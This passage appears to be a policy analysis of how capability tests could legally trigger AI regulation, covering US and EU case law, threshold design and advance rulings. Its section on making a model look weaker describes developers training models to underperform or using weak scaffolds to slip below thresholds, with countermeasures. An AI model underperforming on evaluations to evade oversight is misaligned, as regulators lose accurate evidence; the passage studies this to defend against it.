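*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets the test for how much procedure the U.S. Constitution requires before the government takes something away from a person. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without an in-person hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things: how much the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and what those safeguards would cost the government. It ruled against Eldridge, who had been able to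 respond in writing and could have a full hearing later. The decision to end his benefits also rested mostly on medical reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable.

An authority can calculate part of the risk of error in a capability test. In the opening example, averaging nine runs instead of using one cuts that risk from 25% to 2% for a model one point from the threshold. The eight extra runs of 500 tasks each would cost $4,000 at a hypothetical $1 per attempt, and would probably improve accuracy more than a day of oral argument about the first run. But if the dispute is about the scaffold or a faulty task, extra runs won't help, and the developer needs to see the logs and respond to what they show.

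Courts let officials act first when waiting would be dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to destroy food it considered rotten and leave the owner to sue afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders rely on the same idea, and their 45-day limit makes them easier to defend than an open-ended halt.

If a duty applied to models that scored above 50% on a test, a developer could demand a hearing on whether its model did so, but would have no constitutional right to an individual hearing on whether 50% was the right threshold. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% without giving each owner a hearing, because the increase applied to everyone.

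### What Congress can leave to an agency

An American agency also needs authority from Congress to define the models it regulates. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, gives the example of a statute on the energy use of "small electric motors". The Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers objected that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. *Loper Bright* has since ended that kind of deference, so a judge would now decide which definition fits the statute better.

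An AI agency could face the same objection. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Suppose Congress passed a similar definition and an agency turned it into a score of 50% on one test. If the statute did not expressly let the agency choose the test, a developer could ask a court to prefer another test.

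Express authority would mostly solve this. The Constitution limits how much Congress can delegate, but Congress normally has to provide only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the Supreme Court has used this limit to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935. Some justices want a stricter rule, but the Court kept the existing one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Under the separate "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority for decisions of vast economic or political significance. Halting frontier models would probably be such a decision, while replacing 40 faulty test questions would not.

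### Clear rules, limited powers and a fair hearing in the EU

The EU principle of legal certainty resembles the American ban on vague laws, and neither requires a rule to remove all doubt. The EU standard is stricter for penalties. Since *Könecke* (1984), the Court of Justice has required a clear and unambiguous legal basis even for non-criminal penalties. A vague definition might therefore be enough to place a model in a regulated class but not to fine its developer for not realising it belonged there.

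Under the EU treaties, only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law, but it can let the Commission settle the rest through delegated acts. The *Meroni* judgment (1958) also limits what the Commission can hand to an outside organisation. A testing body could probably replace leaked test questions under detailed instructions, but it could not decide for itself how capable a model must be before duties begin.

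Because EU judges give the Commission latitude on technical questions, they insist that it follow careful procedure. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty. The Commission refused because it thought a European manufacturer made an equivalent one. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid because the expert group behind it lacked the necessary knowledge, the university had had no chance to put its case, and the reasons given were inadequate.

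The Commission's power to designate an AI model also depends on finding the model equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities. If the Commission cited a benchmark score without giving the protocol, the number of runs and the uncertainty, the developer could not check the finding, and a court might annul the designation even if the score was correct.

### Vacuum cleaners with empty bags

In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union considered a test that the regulator had chosen because it was easy to repeat. An EU directive required energy labels to inform buyers about consumption "during use". The Commission's regulation for vacuum cleaners required this to be measured with an empty bag or container. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, objected that many cleaners lose suction and use more energy as they fill with dust. The Commission replied that only an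 empty cleaner gave comparable results in different laboratories.

The court required the test both to come as close as possible to real use, which meant filling the container to some level, and to be scientifically valid. The Commission's test failed the first condition, so the judges did not need to consider the second. They added that if no test could meet both, the Commission could ask the legislature to change the directive. They annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label depended on that test.

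Question-and-answer tests have the same weakness as testing a vacuum cleaner while it is empty. Laboratories can repeat them fairly well, but much of the danger comes from agents with tools, which these tests leave out. If a statute regulated what AI can do in use, an authority could not choose a question-and-answer test merely because its scores were steadier. The EU's AI Act is less explicit than the labelling directive about measuring performance in use. Annex XIII mentions the tools a model can access, but only among several criteria, so a challenge of this kind would be weaker than Dyson's.

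Even Dyson gained less than it wanted. It sued in October 2013 and lost the first round, so the labels were in shops for four years before it won. It then claimed €176 million in damages and lost. According to the Fiji Times, the judges found that the Commission had not "manifestly and gravely" exceeded its discretion. A developer that waited five years for a judgment would probably have stopped selling the model long before the judgment came.

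### Cigarettes with open filter holes

A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking made almost the same complaint about cigarettes, with less success. EU law limits their tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and requires manufacturers to measure them using methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air. The official test leaves these holes open, but smokers partly cover them. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the Dutch public health institute covered the holes and measured up to 26 times the permitted amount of tar.

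The Court of Justice nevertheless upheld the test in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022). According to its press release, *Filter cigarettes* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022), the directive required the ISO methods and mentioned no others. The legislature may rely on outside technical standards if the reference is clear, precise and predictable in its effect. The foundation's scientific studies did not help its case because they appeared after the legislature adopted the directive.

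The Commission had chosen the test in Dyson's case, which used an empty vacuum cleaner, whereas the legislature itself had chosen the cigarette test. The Commission's choice had to fit a directive that it could not change. An AI test named in a statute would therefore be much safer from challenge than one chosen by an authority, even if it was a poor guide to danger. The court judged the cigarette test by what the legislature could have known, so a statutory AI test might also stay legally valid after it became obsolete, which happened to SWE-bench Verified within 18 months.

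Another problem was that the EU had never published the cigarette standards in its Official Journal. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the standards still bound manufacturers, who could obtain them from national standards bodies, but did not bind the general public. A Rotterdam court then sided with the foundation, and the authorities and tobacco companies appealed. In April 2026 the Court of Justice clarified that people who want to check compliance must have free access to the standards, at the EU's expense (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). But under the operative part of *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), anyone who has had access cannot demand a different test on the ground that the standards were not published.

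A mandatory AI protocol should therefore be free for everyone to read, not only for the developers it binds. It is less clear whether secret test questions must be published too. An authority could publish the instructions, the scoring rules and a practice set, and argue that the hidden questions are test material and not part of the standard. A developer could reply that it cannot predict its score without seeing the questions. The cigarette judgments do not settle this, because publishing the whole cigarette test would not have spoiled it.

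### A correction for measurement error

In the third dispute, Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the "conformity factor" for cars' nitrogen oxide emissions in road tests. The legal scholar Tati describes the factor as a correction for measurement error, but the cities thought it simply weakened the emissions limit.

The cities won at first. According to *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities* (General Court of the European Union, 2018), the judges considered the limit an essential element of the law, which the Commission had no power to change. They left open whether technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but reasoned that a correction this large made it impossible to tell whether a car met the legal limit.

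In 2022 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment without deciding whether the factor was lawful. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) explains that the rules governed which cars manufacturers could sell and did not stop a city from restricting traffic. The cities were therefore not "directly concerned" and had no right to sue. The first court's reasoning about measurement error is no longer binding, but another court could still find it persuasive.

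Suppose a statute set a capability threshold of 50% and an authority decided on its own to apply the duties only from 52.5%. The 2018 reasoning might allow that as an adjustment for measurement error, but it probably would not allow them to start at 65%. The Commission has more room under the AI Act than it had with cars, because Article 51 lets it amend the thresholds by delegated act. The safest course is still for the legislature to write the decision rule into the statute.

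The reversal also affects which mistakes reach a court. A developer can challenge a designation addressed to it, but a campaign group that thought the margin too generous would probably meet the same obstacle as the cities. The Dutch foundation avoided that obstacle by asking a national authority to act and suing when the authority refused, but the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. EU courts are therefore likely to hear much more about false positives than about false negatives.

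### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a capability trigger because a company's measured number of users determines whether it has heavier duties. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act lets the Commission adopt a delegated act specifying how to count users, but the Commission had not done so when it made its first designations in April 2023. Zalando, an online fashion shop, complained that some platforms had reported visitors and others only customers who logged in.

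Zalando had more than 83 million users but argued that only about 30 million counted, because the Act covers the goods other sellers offer on its site and not the goods it sells itself. It based this figure on those sellers' share of sales. The General Court rejected the argument in September 2025. According to *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), Zalando could not separate the people who had seen other sellers' offers from those who had not, so the Commission could count them all.

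The court also rejected the complaint about legal certainty. According to the law firm analysis *Zalando v Commission* (A&L Goodbody, 2025), the judges held that the missing delegated act did not make the duty unlawful. Each company had to choose a reliable method that did not underestimate its number of users. A&L Goodbody thinks the ruling reduces the pressure on the Commission to publish a method.

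A week later, the same court annulled the fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok for supervising them. The fees depended partly on user numbers, which the companies counted differently, so the Commission had devised a common method using data from two outside firms and attached a description of it to each decision. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that a common method was lawful and served equal treatment. But the method was an essential part of the fee, and the Act required the Commission to set it out in detail in a delegated act. By setting it out in individual decisions instead, the Commission had avoided scrutiny by national experts, the Parliament and the Council.

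The Commission had objected that it might have to update a detailed method every year. The judges rejected this objection and required the delegated act to contain at least "sufficiently detailed elements" of the method. That leaves some room to update an AI test, because a delegated act could fix the type of task, the scaffold, the budget and the decision rule while a testing body replaced the questions. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission could comply by amending its existing delegated regulation.

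The court kept the decision in force until the Commission corrected the mistake, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, so TikTok did not get its money back immediately. It did so because TikTok still owed a fee in principle and the Commission needed the money for supervision. *Digital Services Act* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) confirms that the same applied to Meta. If an AI developer won on a similar point, a court could well leave the safety duties in place while the Commission rewrote the test.

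Together, the September 2025 judgments create an awkward incentive to avoid setting out a common method. The Commission could designate Zalando without publishing any counting method, but lost against TikTok after setting one out in the wrong document. An AI Office that attached a common test protocol to every designation would risk the objection TikTok raised, while one that explained each decision separately might avoid it. The Office could defend a common protocol because the AI Act does not oblige the Commission to set out a detailed method, as the fee provision did. But a change of scaffold can move a model's score by 15 points, so the protocol looks like an essential part of deciding who is regulated.

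### A duty without a published method

The Commission could rely heavily on *Zalando* to defend the AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities". The judges accepted that a large company must work out for itself how to measure something when the law doesn't specify a method. Many developers can use the compute presumption to determine provisionally whether their model has such capabilities, and a developer can argue its case to the Commission before it designates the model.

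A developer could reply that the Digital Services Act contains a number. Zalando knew that the threshold was 45 million and disputed only whom to count, whereas a model developer knows neither the test nor the passing score, which rises as competitors' models improve. Zalando also had its own visitor records, but a developer may not know which scaffold or token budget a rival used to obtain a published score. This objection is serious under the cigarette judgments' standard that a firm must be able to determine its position.

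The outcome probably depends on how the Commission uses the definition. A court is unlikely to strike it down altogether, since some models plainly meet it. A well-reasoned designation that applied only to the future would also have a good chance of surviving review, especially if several tests pointed the same way. The Commission would have the weakest case if it fined a developer whose model was below the compute threshold for failing to notify it of a capability that no official test had defined. *Könecke* in the EU and *General Electric* in the United States both weigh against such a fine.

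American courts would probably distinguish between the rule and the penalty in the same way. SB 1047's early definition would have been somewhat easier to defend than the EU's because its standard was a fixed level of performance from 2024. A developer could at least have compared its model with one from that year, though two commonly used benchmarks might have produced different results.

### A published method with noisy results

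A duty that depends on a noisy test is easier to defend against a vagueness challenge if the test's protocol is complete and public. The law then defines the fact that must be proved, and under *Williams*, difficulty in proving that fact does not make the law vague. Washington's Court of Appeals likewise allowed breath-test results as evidence without a confidence interval.

The developer's best argument would be about equal treatment. If an authority ran the opening example's test once on each of two identical models with a true score of 51%, it would give them different legal statuses 38% of the time. In the EU, treating comparable cases differently is unlawful if it is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. An American court could reach a similar result by calling the decision arbitrary. Averaging nine runs per model would reduce the figure to about 4%. Because the extra runs cost so little,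 an authority would struggle to justify relying on one run for a borderline model.

A statute can also require more consistency than the Constitution does. American car safety standards must be "objective", and in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), an appeals court interpreted this to mean that a test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions. It held that the government had not specified its crash-test dummies well enough to meet this requirement. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out a single run of any agent test whose results vary randomly. A legislature that wants an objective AI test should therefore define how closely repeated results must agree.

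Known systematic errors are harder to defend than random ones. If an authority had seen DeepSeek's R1 run out of tokens during a test and used the score anyway, the developer or a competitor could argue that the authority had not examined the evidence carefully. Averaging a hundred such runs would not help the authority, and neither would publishing the faulty token limit, unless the legislature had prescribed that limit.

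### Cases and evidence that would settle the question

The most useful EU case would be a challenge to the designation of a model trained with less than 10^25 operations. The compute presumption would not apply, so the court would have to decide whether "high-impact capabilities" is clear enough on its own and how much the Commission must explain about its tests. Zalando announced that it would appeal, and the Court of Justice could then settle whether a law may let the companies it regulates choose the method, though a dispute over a secret test would require a separate ruling.

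The United States has no federal law that bases AI duties on a capability test. If Congress enacted one, the most informative challenge would probably come from a developer whose model scored near the threshold, because judges would then have to examine the test protocol as well as the statute's wording.

An authority could gather evidence before anyone sued. It could give ten qualified laboratories the legal definition and ask each to classify the same 20 models, first without an official protocol and then with one. If nearly all the laboratories agreed in the first round except on models close to the leaders, the phrase "high-impact capabilities" would have a usable meaning. If they split on many models, a developer could cite the result as evidence that nobody knew what the law required, much as General Electric benefited from the disagreement among the EPA's offices. In the second round,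 the laboratories should disagree only about as often as expected from the known measurement error. More disagreement would mean the protocol still left out something important, such as the position of Chrysler's test block.

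## One threshold or graduated duties

A noisy test can give two identical models different legal statuses. The harm depends on how much the duties differ. A wrong result would hardly matter if scoring 50% instead of 49% only obliged a developer to send the authority a form, but it could cost millions if the developer had to rebuild its security and delay a release. A legislature can therefore reduce the harm by improving the test or by making the duties differ less between adjacent scores.

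It has four main designs to choose from:

- A cliff imposes all the duties at one score.
- Tiers impose them in several steps, with the lightest duties first.
- A continuous rule raises the burden with every fraction of a point.
- Separate entry and exit thresholds require a higher score to put a model in the class than to keep it there. A legislature can combine them with a cliff or with tiers.

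### One test, three bills

Suppose, for illustration, that the full set of duties costs a developer $20 million a year. Under a cliff, the developer pays nothing below 50% and $20 million at 50% or above. Under a tiered rule, the cost rises by $4 million at each of 46%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 54%. Under a continuous rule, it rises by $2 million per percentage point between 45% and 55%. The test is the one from the opening example, where a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

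| Design | 49% model: correct burden | 49% model: expected burden | 51% model: correct burden | 51% model: expected burden | Average error for either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | $0 | $5.0m | $20m | $15.0m | $5.0m |
| Five tiers | $8m | $8.0m | $12m | $12.0m | $2.2m |
| Continuous | $8m | $8.0m | $12m | $12.0m | $2.4m |

Because of measurement error, the developer of the 51% model can't know whether a single threshold will cost it nothing or $20 million. Its expected cost is $15 million. Under the tiers, it has a 95% chance of paying between $8 million and $16 million, which it can budget for.

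Tiers don't reduce the total error, though. If models' true scores were spread evenly over a 40-point range around the threshold, a single run would put 3% of them on the wrong side of the cliff and about 14% in the wrong tier. The average mistake would be $20 million under the cliff and $4.4 million under the tiers, so the error would average about $0.6 million per model tested under either design. Tiers divide that error among more firms, which is still an advantage if a small developer could survive a $4 million mistake but not a $20 million one.

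Averaging more runs is a far cheaper way to deal with random error than graduating duties. The better argument for graduated duties is that they limit the effect of errors that averaging doesn't remove. If an unsuitable scaffold lowers the 51% model's score to 47%, its developer would avoid the whole $20 million under a single threshold but only $8 million under graduated duties, however many runs were averaged.

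### Smaller steps for banks

American bank regulators already use tiers and may move closer to a continuous rule. The largest banks must hold extra capital, and the amount depends on a score for how much damage a bank's failure would do. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains that the current requirement mostly rises by half a percentage point for each 100-point band of the score, and it proposes to reduce these "cliff effects". Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) says the steps would shrink to a tenth of a percentage point.

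*Banks fear G-Sib tweak will increase capital volatility* reported senior bankers' complaint that an earlier version of that idea would mean "death by one thousand cuts". A bank that stays inside a wide band can ignore small changes in its score, but with narrow bands it has to adjust its capital repeatedly. AI developers could make the same complaint if their duties changed with every retest.

A rule can also require any amount of capital, but many AI duties can't be scaled so finely. A developer can't partly secure a model's weights or partly report an incident, but it can vary how often it tests a model, how closely it monitors users and how much insurance it buys. A fully continuous rule would therefore suit an insurance requirement or a supervision fee better than a security duty. For most other duties, a legislature would have to increase the requirements in steps.

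### Separate entry and exit thresholds

An authority may retest an unchanged model, for instance because the test has a new version. With one threshold at 50% and one run per test, the 51% model would change status at 38% of retests. Its developer might hire a security team in spring, dismiss it in autumn and need it again the next year.

If a model instead entered the class at 52% and left it only below 48%, the 51% model would change status at about 4% of retests in the long run. But two models with the same score of 50% could then have different duties because one had once scored 52%. The law would also need a rule for new models, which have no earlier status to keep. An entry threshold of 52% works like a guard band in the developer's favour, so three in four single runs would initially leave the 51% model out of the class.

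Setting entry at 50% and exit at 46% would protect the public better. However, a model with a true score of 49% would eventually spend about 92% of its time in the class, because one lucky run would put it in and only a very poor run would take it out.

France uses a waiting period instead of two different numbers. Under a 2019 law, a firm takes on most duties tied to a staff threshold only after it has been at or above the threshold for five consecutive years, and a single full year below it ends them. *Amendement no 520* to the bill, proposed by members of parliament El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher, would have cut the five years to three. It warned that firms would plan several years ahead to avoid their duties.

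That design favours the firm both when duties begin and when they end, and an AI law should do the opposite. A leading model may be obsolete within a year, so a long waiting period would exempt nearly every such model. Duties could begin after one properly averaged score above the threshold and end only after two successive scores below the exit line.

### How firms behave near a cliff

Firms also change their behaviour when they know where a threshold is. In the United States, a new car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon incurs a $1,000 "gas guzzler" tax, while one rated at 22.5 incurs none. The tax rises in further steps to $7,700. Fuel economy labels have similar cut-offs because they show whole numbers, so a tiny improvement can add a full mile per gallon to the figure buyers see.

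Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, looked at whether ratings cluster on the favourable side of these cut-offs and found that manufacturers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment. Since the tax has eleven steps, this is also evidence that tiers would not end such behaviour. Each step gives a manufacturer near it a reason to gain a tenth of a mile per gallon.

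In France, a firm with 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) is the best-known study of such a cliff for whole firms. It used tax records on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure how far the number of firms around 50 employees departed from the usual smooth decline with size. Many manufacturers had 49 employees and few had 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47.

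From these distortions, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Yet in their model, the jump in a firm's costs at the 50th employee was only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay, or roughly €6,700. If that is right, even a small jump in costs can cause firms to cluster visibly just below a threshold.

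But much of the cluster may be due to under-reporting. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compared the number of staff that employers declared on their tax returns with a count based on social security records, which are much harder to manipulate. The peak at 49 disappeared in the social security count. The share of firms declaring too few staff rose from about 50% to 70% near the threshold. Firms also gained from under-reporting. The share with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared number reached 50, but did not jump when the social security count reached 50.

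A French government study supports this. In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees and 537 with 50 in the 2018 tax data, but found no marked cluster just below 50 in verified payroll data. They did find about 4,400 more firms than expected with 30 to 49 employees, so the threshold may discourage some firms from growing well before they reach it. They call this effect modest, and the 2019 law had not visibly changed it by 2022, the third year it applied.

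The French evidence therefore supports abolishing sharp thresholds less than it first appeared to. It is a better argument against letting firms report the number that decides their duties, particularly where nobody checks that number and there is no real penalty for a false one.

### Making a model look weaker

An AI developer has more ways to lower a score than a French employer has to lower a headcount. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two. The developer can train the model to do badly, either on all the tests or only on the one that lowers the total score most. It can also leave the model unchanged and test it with a weak scaffold or poor prompts.

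A model that scores just above a threshold can be brought below it with very little cheating. In one worked example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11 against a threshold of 0.99. About eight more wrong answers on GPQA-diamond, a drop of four percentage points, would have put it below the threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several countermeasures, which differ in strength:

| Countermeasure | Where it works | Where it fails |
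|---|---|---|
| Reputation: a low score puts off customers | Large drops on well-known tests | Small drops, and tests of dangerous skills that few customers want |
| A ban on training on the test questions, to raise or lower scores | Crude cheating that leaves statistical traces or that an employee reports | Training on similar questions |
| A detailed protocol | Question-and-answer tests | Agent tests, where more is left to the tester |
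| Hidden questions | A model trained to fail the public ones | A model trained to fail the whole subject |
| The authority's higher score prevails | False or careless reports | A weak method that the developer openly declares |

The last rule is the most useful, but the authority's score takes precedence only if the authority gets "substantially better performance" with the methods the developer says it used. If a developer declares a poor scaffold, the authority will repeat the poor result. The law should instead let the authority use any method the official protocol allows, and require the developer to disclose the best method it has used internally.

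The word "substantially" is worth keeping if the law defines it. If the higher of two honest single runs always counted, the chance of wrongly classifying a 49% model would rise from 25% to 44%. If the authority's score prevailed only when the gap was larger than random variation would explain (about 4.2 points for single runs), the chance would be about 27%. A developer could then safely hide three points, but if each side averaged nine runs, the permitted gap would fall to 1.4 points.

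A law should also distinguish hiding an ability from removing it. A developer that makes its model permanently worse at designing pathogens has done what the legislature wanted. The authority could check by training the model briefly on similar tasks. If the model's score rose much faster than those of comparable models, the ability was probably still there.

Tiers make cheating less profitable for a developer whose model scores near the middle of the range. In the invented example, a developer that lowered the 51% model's score by two points would save about $10 million a year under the cliff and $4 million under the tiers. If the effort and the risk of a fine came to $5 million, cheating would be worthwhile only under the cliff. But tiers would give developers a reason to cheat if their models scored anywhere from about 46% to 55%.

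Bank regulators have found another weakness that graduated steps don't fix. Several of the measures behind a bank's score count only its position on 31 December, and some large banks have reported lower figures on that date than at other times of the year. The Federal Reserve wants to use daily or monthly averages instead. An AI authority could similarly choose the test date itself and test the version customers use.

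### The case for keeping one line

One threshold is simpler than several. Customers, insurers and journalists can tell whether a model is regulated without knowing what "tier 3" involves. The authority has only one boundary to defend and can spend its testing budget on the few models close to it. Inspectors need to learn only one set of duties.

Every extra tier adds a boundary that a developer can dispute. In the example, the 51% model has a 25% chance of a wrong result under a single threshold but a 50% chance of being put in the wrong tier under graduated duties. Defenders of tiers can reply that less money is at stake in each dispute. If it costs $5 million to fight a classification, a developer has no financial reason to contest a $4 million step. That reply is fair for a single decision, but less so if the same step applies for several years.

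The five tiers in the example are also too narrow. If each tier were four standard uncertainties wide, a model whose true score was in the middle of a tier would get a measured score outside it less than 5% of the time. Each tier would then be six points wide with a single run, or two points wide with nine runs. Since scaffolds and graders add errors that more runs don't remove, current agent tests can probably support only two or three wide tiers.

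The first tier should contain duties that impose little burden if the score is wrong. Vanschoren's two-stage testing works this way, because a model that crosses the capability threshold mainly undergoes further tests. A duty to secure the weights could apply at a higher tier, after those tests have confirmed the result.

### Steps based on size

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers, but none depends on a model's measured ability. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" one must also retain a licensed evaluator. The upper tiers depend on revenue and AI development spending, with thresholds of $50 million and $1 billion for large developers and $5 billion and $10 billion for very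 large ones. About five companies would be in the top tier.

The bill counts spending over 36 months, so one unusual quarter is unlikely to move a firm between tiers. Size is a sensible guide to what a firm can afford, but a small laboratory with an exceptionally capable model would have only the basic duties, while a rich company with a mediocre model would need a licensed evaluator. A legislature could use size to decide who pays for outside testing, and test results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

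### Evidence that would decide the design

A legislature first needs to know what each duty costs and whether developers can carry it out in part. If most of the cost comes from one indivisible duty, such as securing the weights, graduated duties would still create a large jump in cost at the tier that includes it.

The legislature also needs to know how developers respond to the threshold. For a year before any duty applied, developers could report their own scores under the official protocol while the authority tested the same models separately, and both would continue after the duties began. If developers' scores then fell relative to the authority's, but only for models near the threshold, the problem would be false or careless reporting. The legislature could keep a single threshold and rely on the authority's tests. If the authority's own scores also began to cluster just below the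 threshold, developers would be either limiting their models' abilities or hiding them, and retraining a few of those models would help to show which. Hidden abilities would be a reason to spread the duties over several thresholds, so that developers gained less by scoring just below any one of them.

The French studies had hundreds of firms at each size, whereas only a few dozen AI models might come near a threshold over several years. A cluster among so few would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the authority would learn more from the gap between the two scores for each model.

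## How firms can learn their status in advance

A developer can plan for one threshold or several only if it knows in time which duties will apply to its model. With a capability trigger, it finds out only when the finished model is tested, after it has spent nearly all of the training budget. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. If the threshold is 50% and the model scores 51%, the developer may need better security, outside evaluators and a later release date, which it can't arrange in a week. If it prepares for these duties and the model scores 49%, it has spent money on preparations the law didn't require.

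### Forecasts from smaller models and earlier checkpoints

Developers often train small models first and extrapolate to larger ones. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for two larger models, using about 1% of the compute those models needed. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within two points of the larger models' actual scores. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined earlier data and found that scores closely followed the expected trend in only 39% of cases.

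In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%. An error of six points is respectable for a forecast a year ahead, but it is too large for a developer near a threshold to rely on. The forecast was also above the highest score possible without solving the tasks that OpenAI later found to be faulty, and forecasters can't allow for defects that nobody has found yet.

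A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, gives better evidence because it comes from the actual run. But it can still mislead if important training follows. DeepSWE-preview, for example, is Qwen3-32B after further reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests at the usual temperature, it scored 10.5 points higher than Qwen3-32B with one scaffold and 15 points higher with the other.

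The error in a forecast adds to the error in the final test:

u = √(u_f² + u_t²)

Here u_f is the standard uncertainty of the forecast and u_t is that of the test. In the opening example, u_t is 0.5 points for an average of nine runs. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the developer wants to be 95% sure which side of it the final score will fall on. If u_f is 2 points, the developer needs a forecast below 46.6% or above 53.4%. If u_f is 5 points, the uncertain range runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and more runs of the final test would hardly narrow it.

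### What existing tools offer

Other fields let firms reduce legal uncertainty before they act, in several ways:

| Tool | What the firm submits | What it receives | Whom it binds | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export classification | Technical details and a proposed category | The product's category, in principle within 14 days | The export control agency, but not other agencies | When the product or the rules change |
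| FDA device classification request | A description of the medical device and its use | The agency's view of the device's class and duties, within 60 days | Nobody | When the device or the rules change |
| EU binding tariff information | A description of the goods, sometimes with samples | A customs code, normally within 120 days | EU customs authorities and the importer | After three years, or earlier if the tariff changes |
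| US private letter ruling on tax | A full account of a planned transaction | A statement of how tax law applies, often after six months or more | The tax authority, for that taxpayer only | When the facts differ, the law changes or the authority revokes it |
| No-action letter | An account of planned conduct | A statement that an agency's staff will not recommend enforcement | Usually nobody, including courts | When the conduct changes or the staff withdraw it |
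| Code of practice | A signature and regular reports | A recognised way to show compliance | The regulator, but only as a matter of policy | When the firm withdraws or the regulator stops accepting the code |
| EU harmonised standard | Documents showing that it follows the standard | A presumption that it complies with the law | Authorities, until they prove otherwise | When the EU withdraws its recognition |
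| Statutory safe harbour | Usually nothing until someone sues | A defence against liability | Courts | When the statute says so |

A firm can use the first four tools to find out which category it is in, while a code or a standard mostly explains how to comply once the firm knows.

A tax or customs ruling applies the law to facts that the applicant describes, and the US tax authority ordinarily won't rule on questions that are mainly factual. A future model's ability is not yet a fact, so an AI authority could give only a conditional answer, such as "exempt if the finished model averages less than 49% under this protocol". The developer would then know which scaffold, test version and decision rule apply, and would be uncertain only about how the finished model will score.

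The ruling should also bind every official who could restrict the model for the same reason. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the US government used export control powers on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. A ruling that bound only an AI regulator would not have prevented that.

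### Advance answers under the AI Act

The EU's closest equivalent to an advance ruling is a decision that a model above the compute threshold does not belong in the regulated class. A developer can ask for it before training starts, and the European Commission (2025) accepts forecast benchmark scores as evidence. This exemption has no expiry date or guaranteed minimum length. If an important fact changes or proves to have been wrong, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission may reverse the decision. The Commission can also designate the model later.

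Developers below the compute threshold can't use this procedure. The list of submissions in the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* includes notifications, requests for reassessment and incident reports, but no request for a ruling on a smaller model. A footnote gives these developers some reassurance. Until the Commission adopts a delegated act on the thresholds or benchmarks, developers must notify it only if they reach the compute threshold or use enough compute to modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

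Yet under the same guidelines, a model enters the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. A developer could therefore have to meet the safety duties without having to notify the Commission. The guidelines are not binding and the Commission can change them, but EU courts normally expect it to follow its own published guidelines or explain why it hasn't. The Commission could therefore defend a fine for neglecting the safety duties somewhat more easily than one for failing to notify.

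### The EU code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and a safety chapter for those with systemic risk. The European Commission promised signatories "greater predictability". In practice they get three things:

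- They can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.
- The Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the code.
- It may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out.

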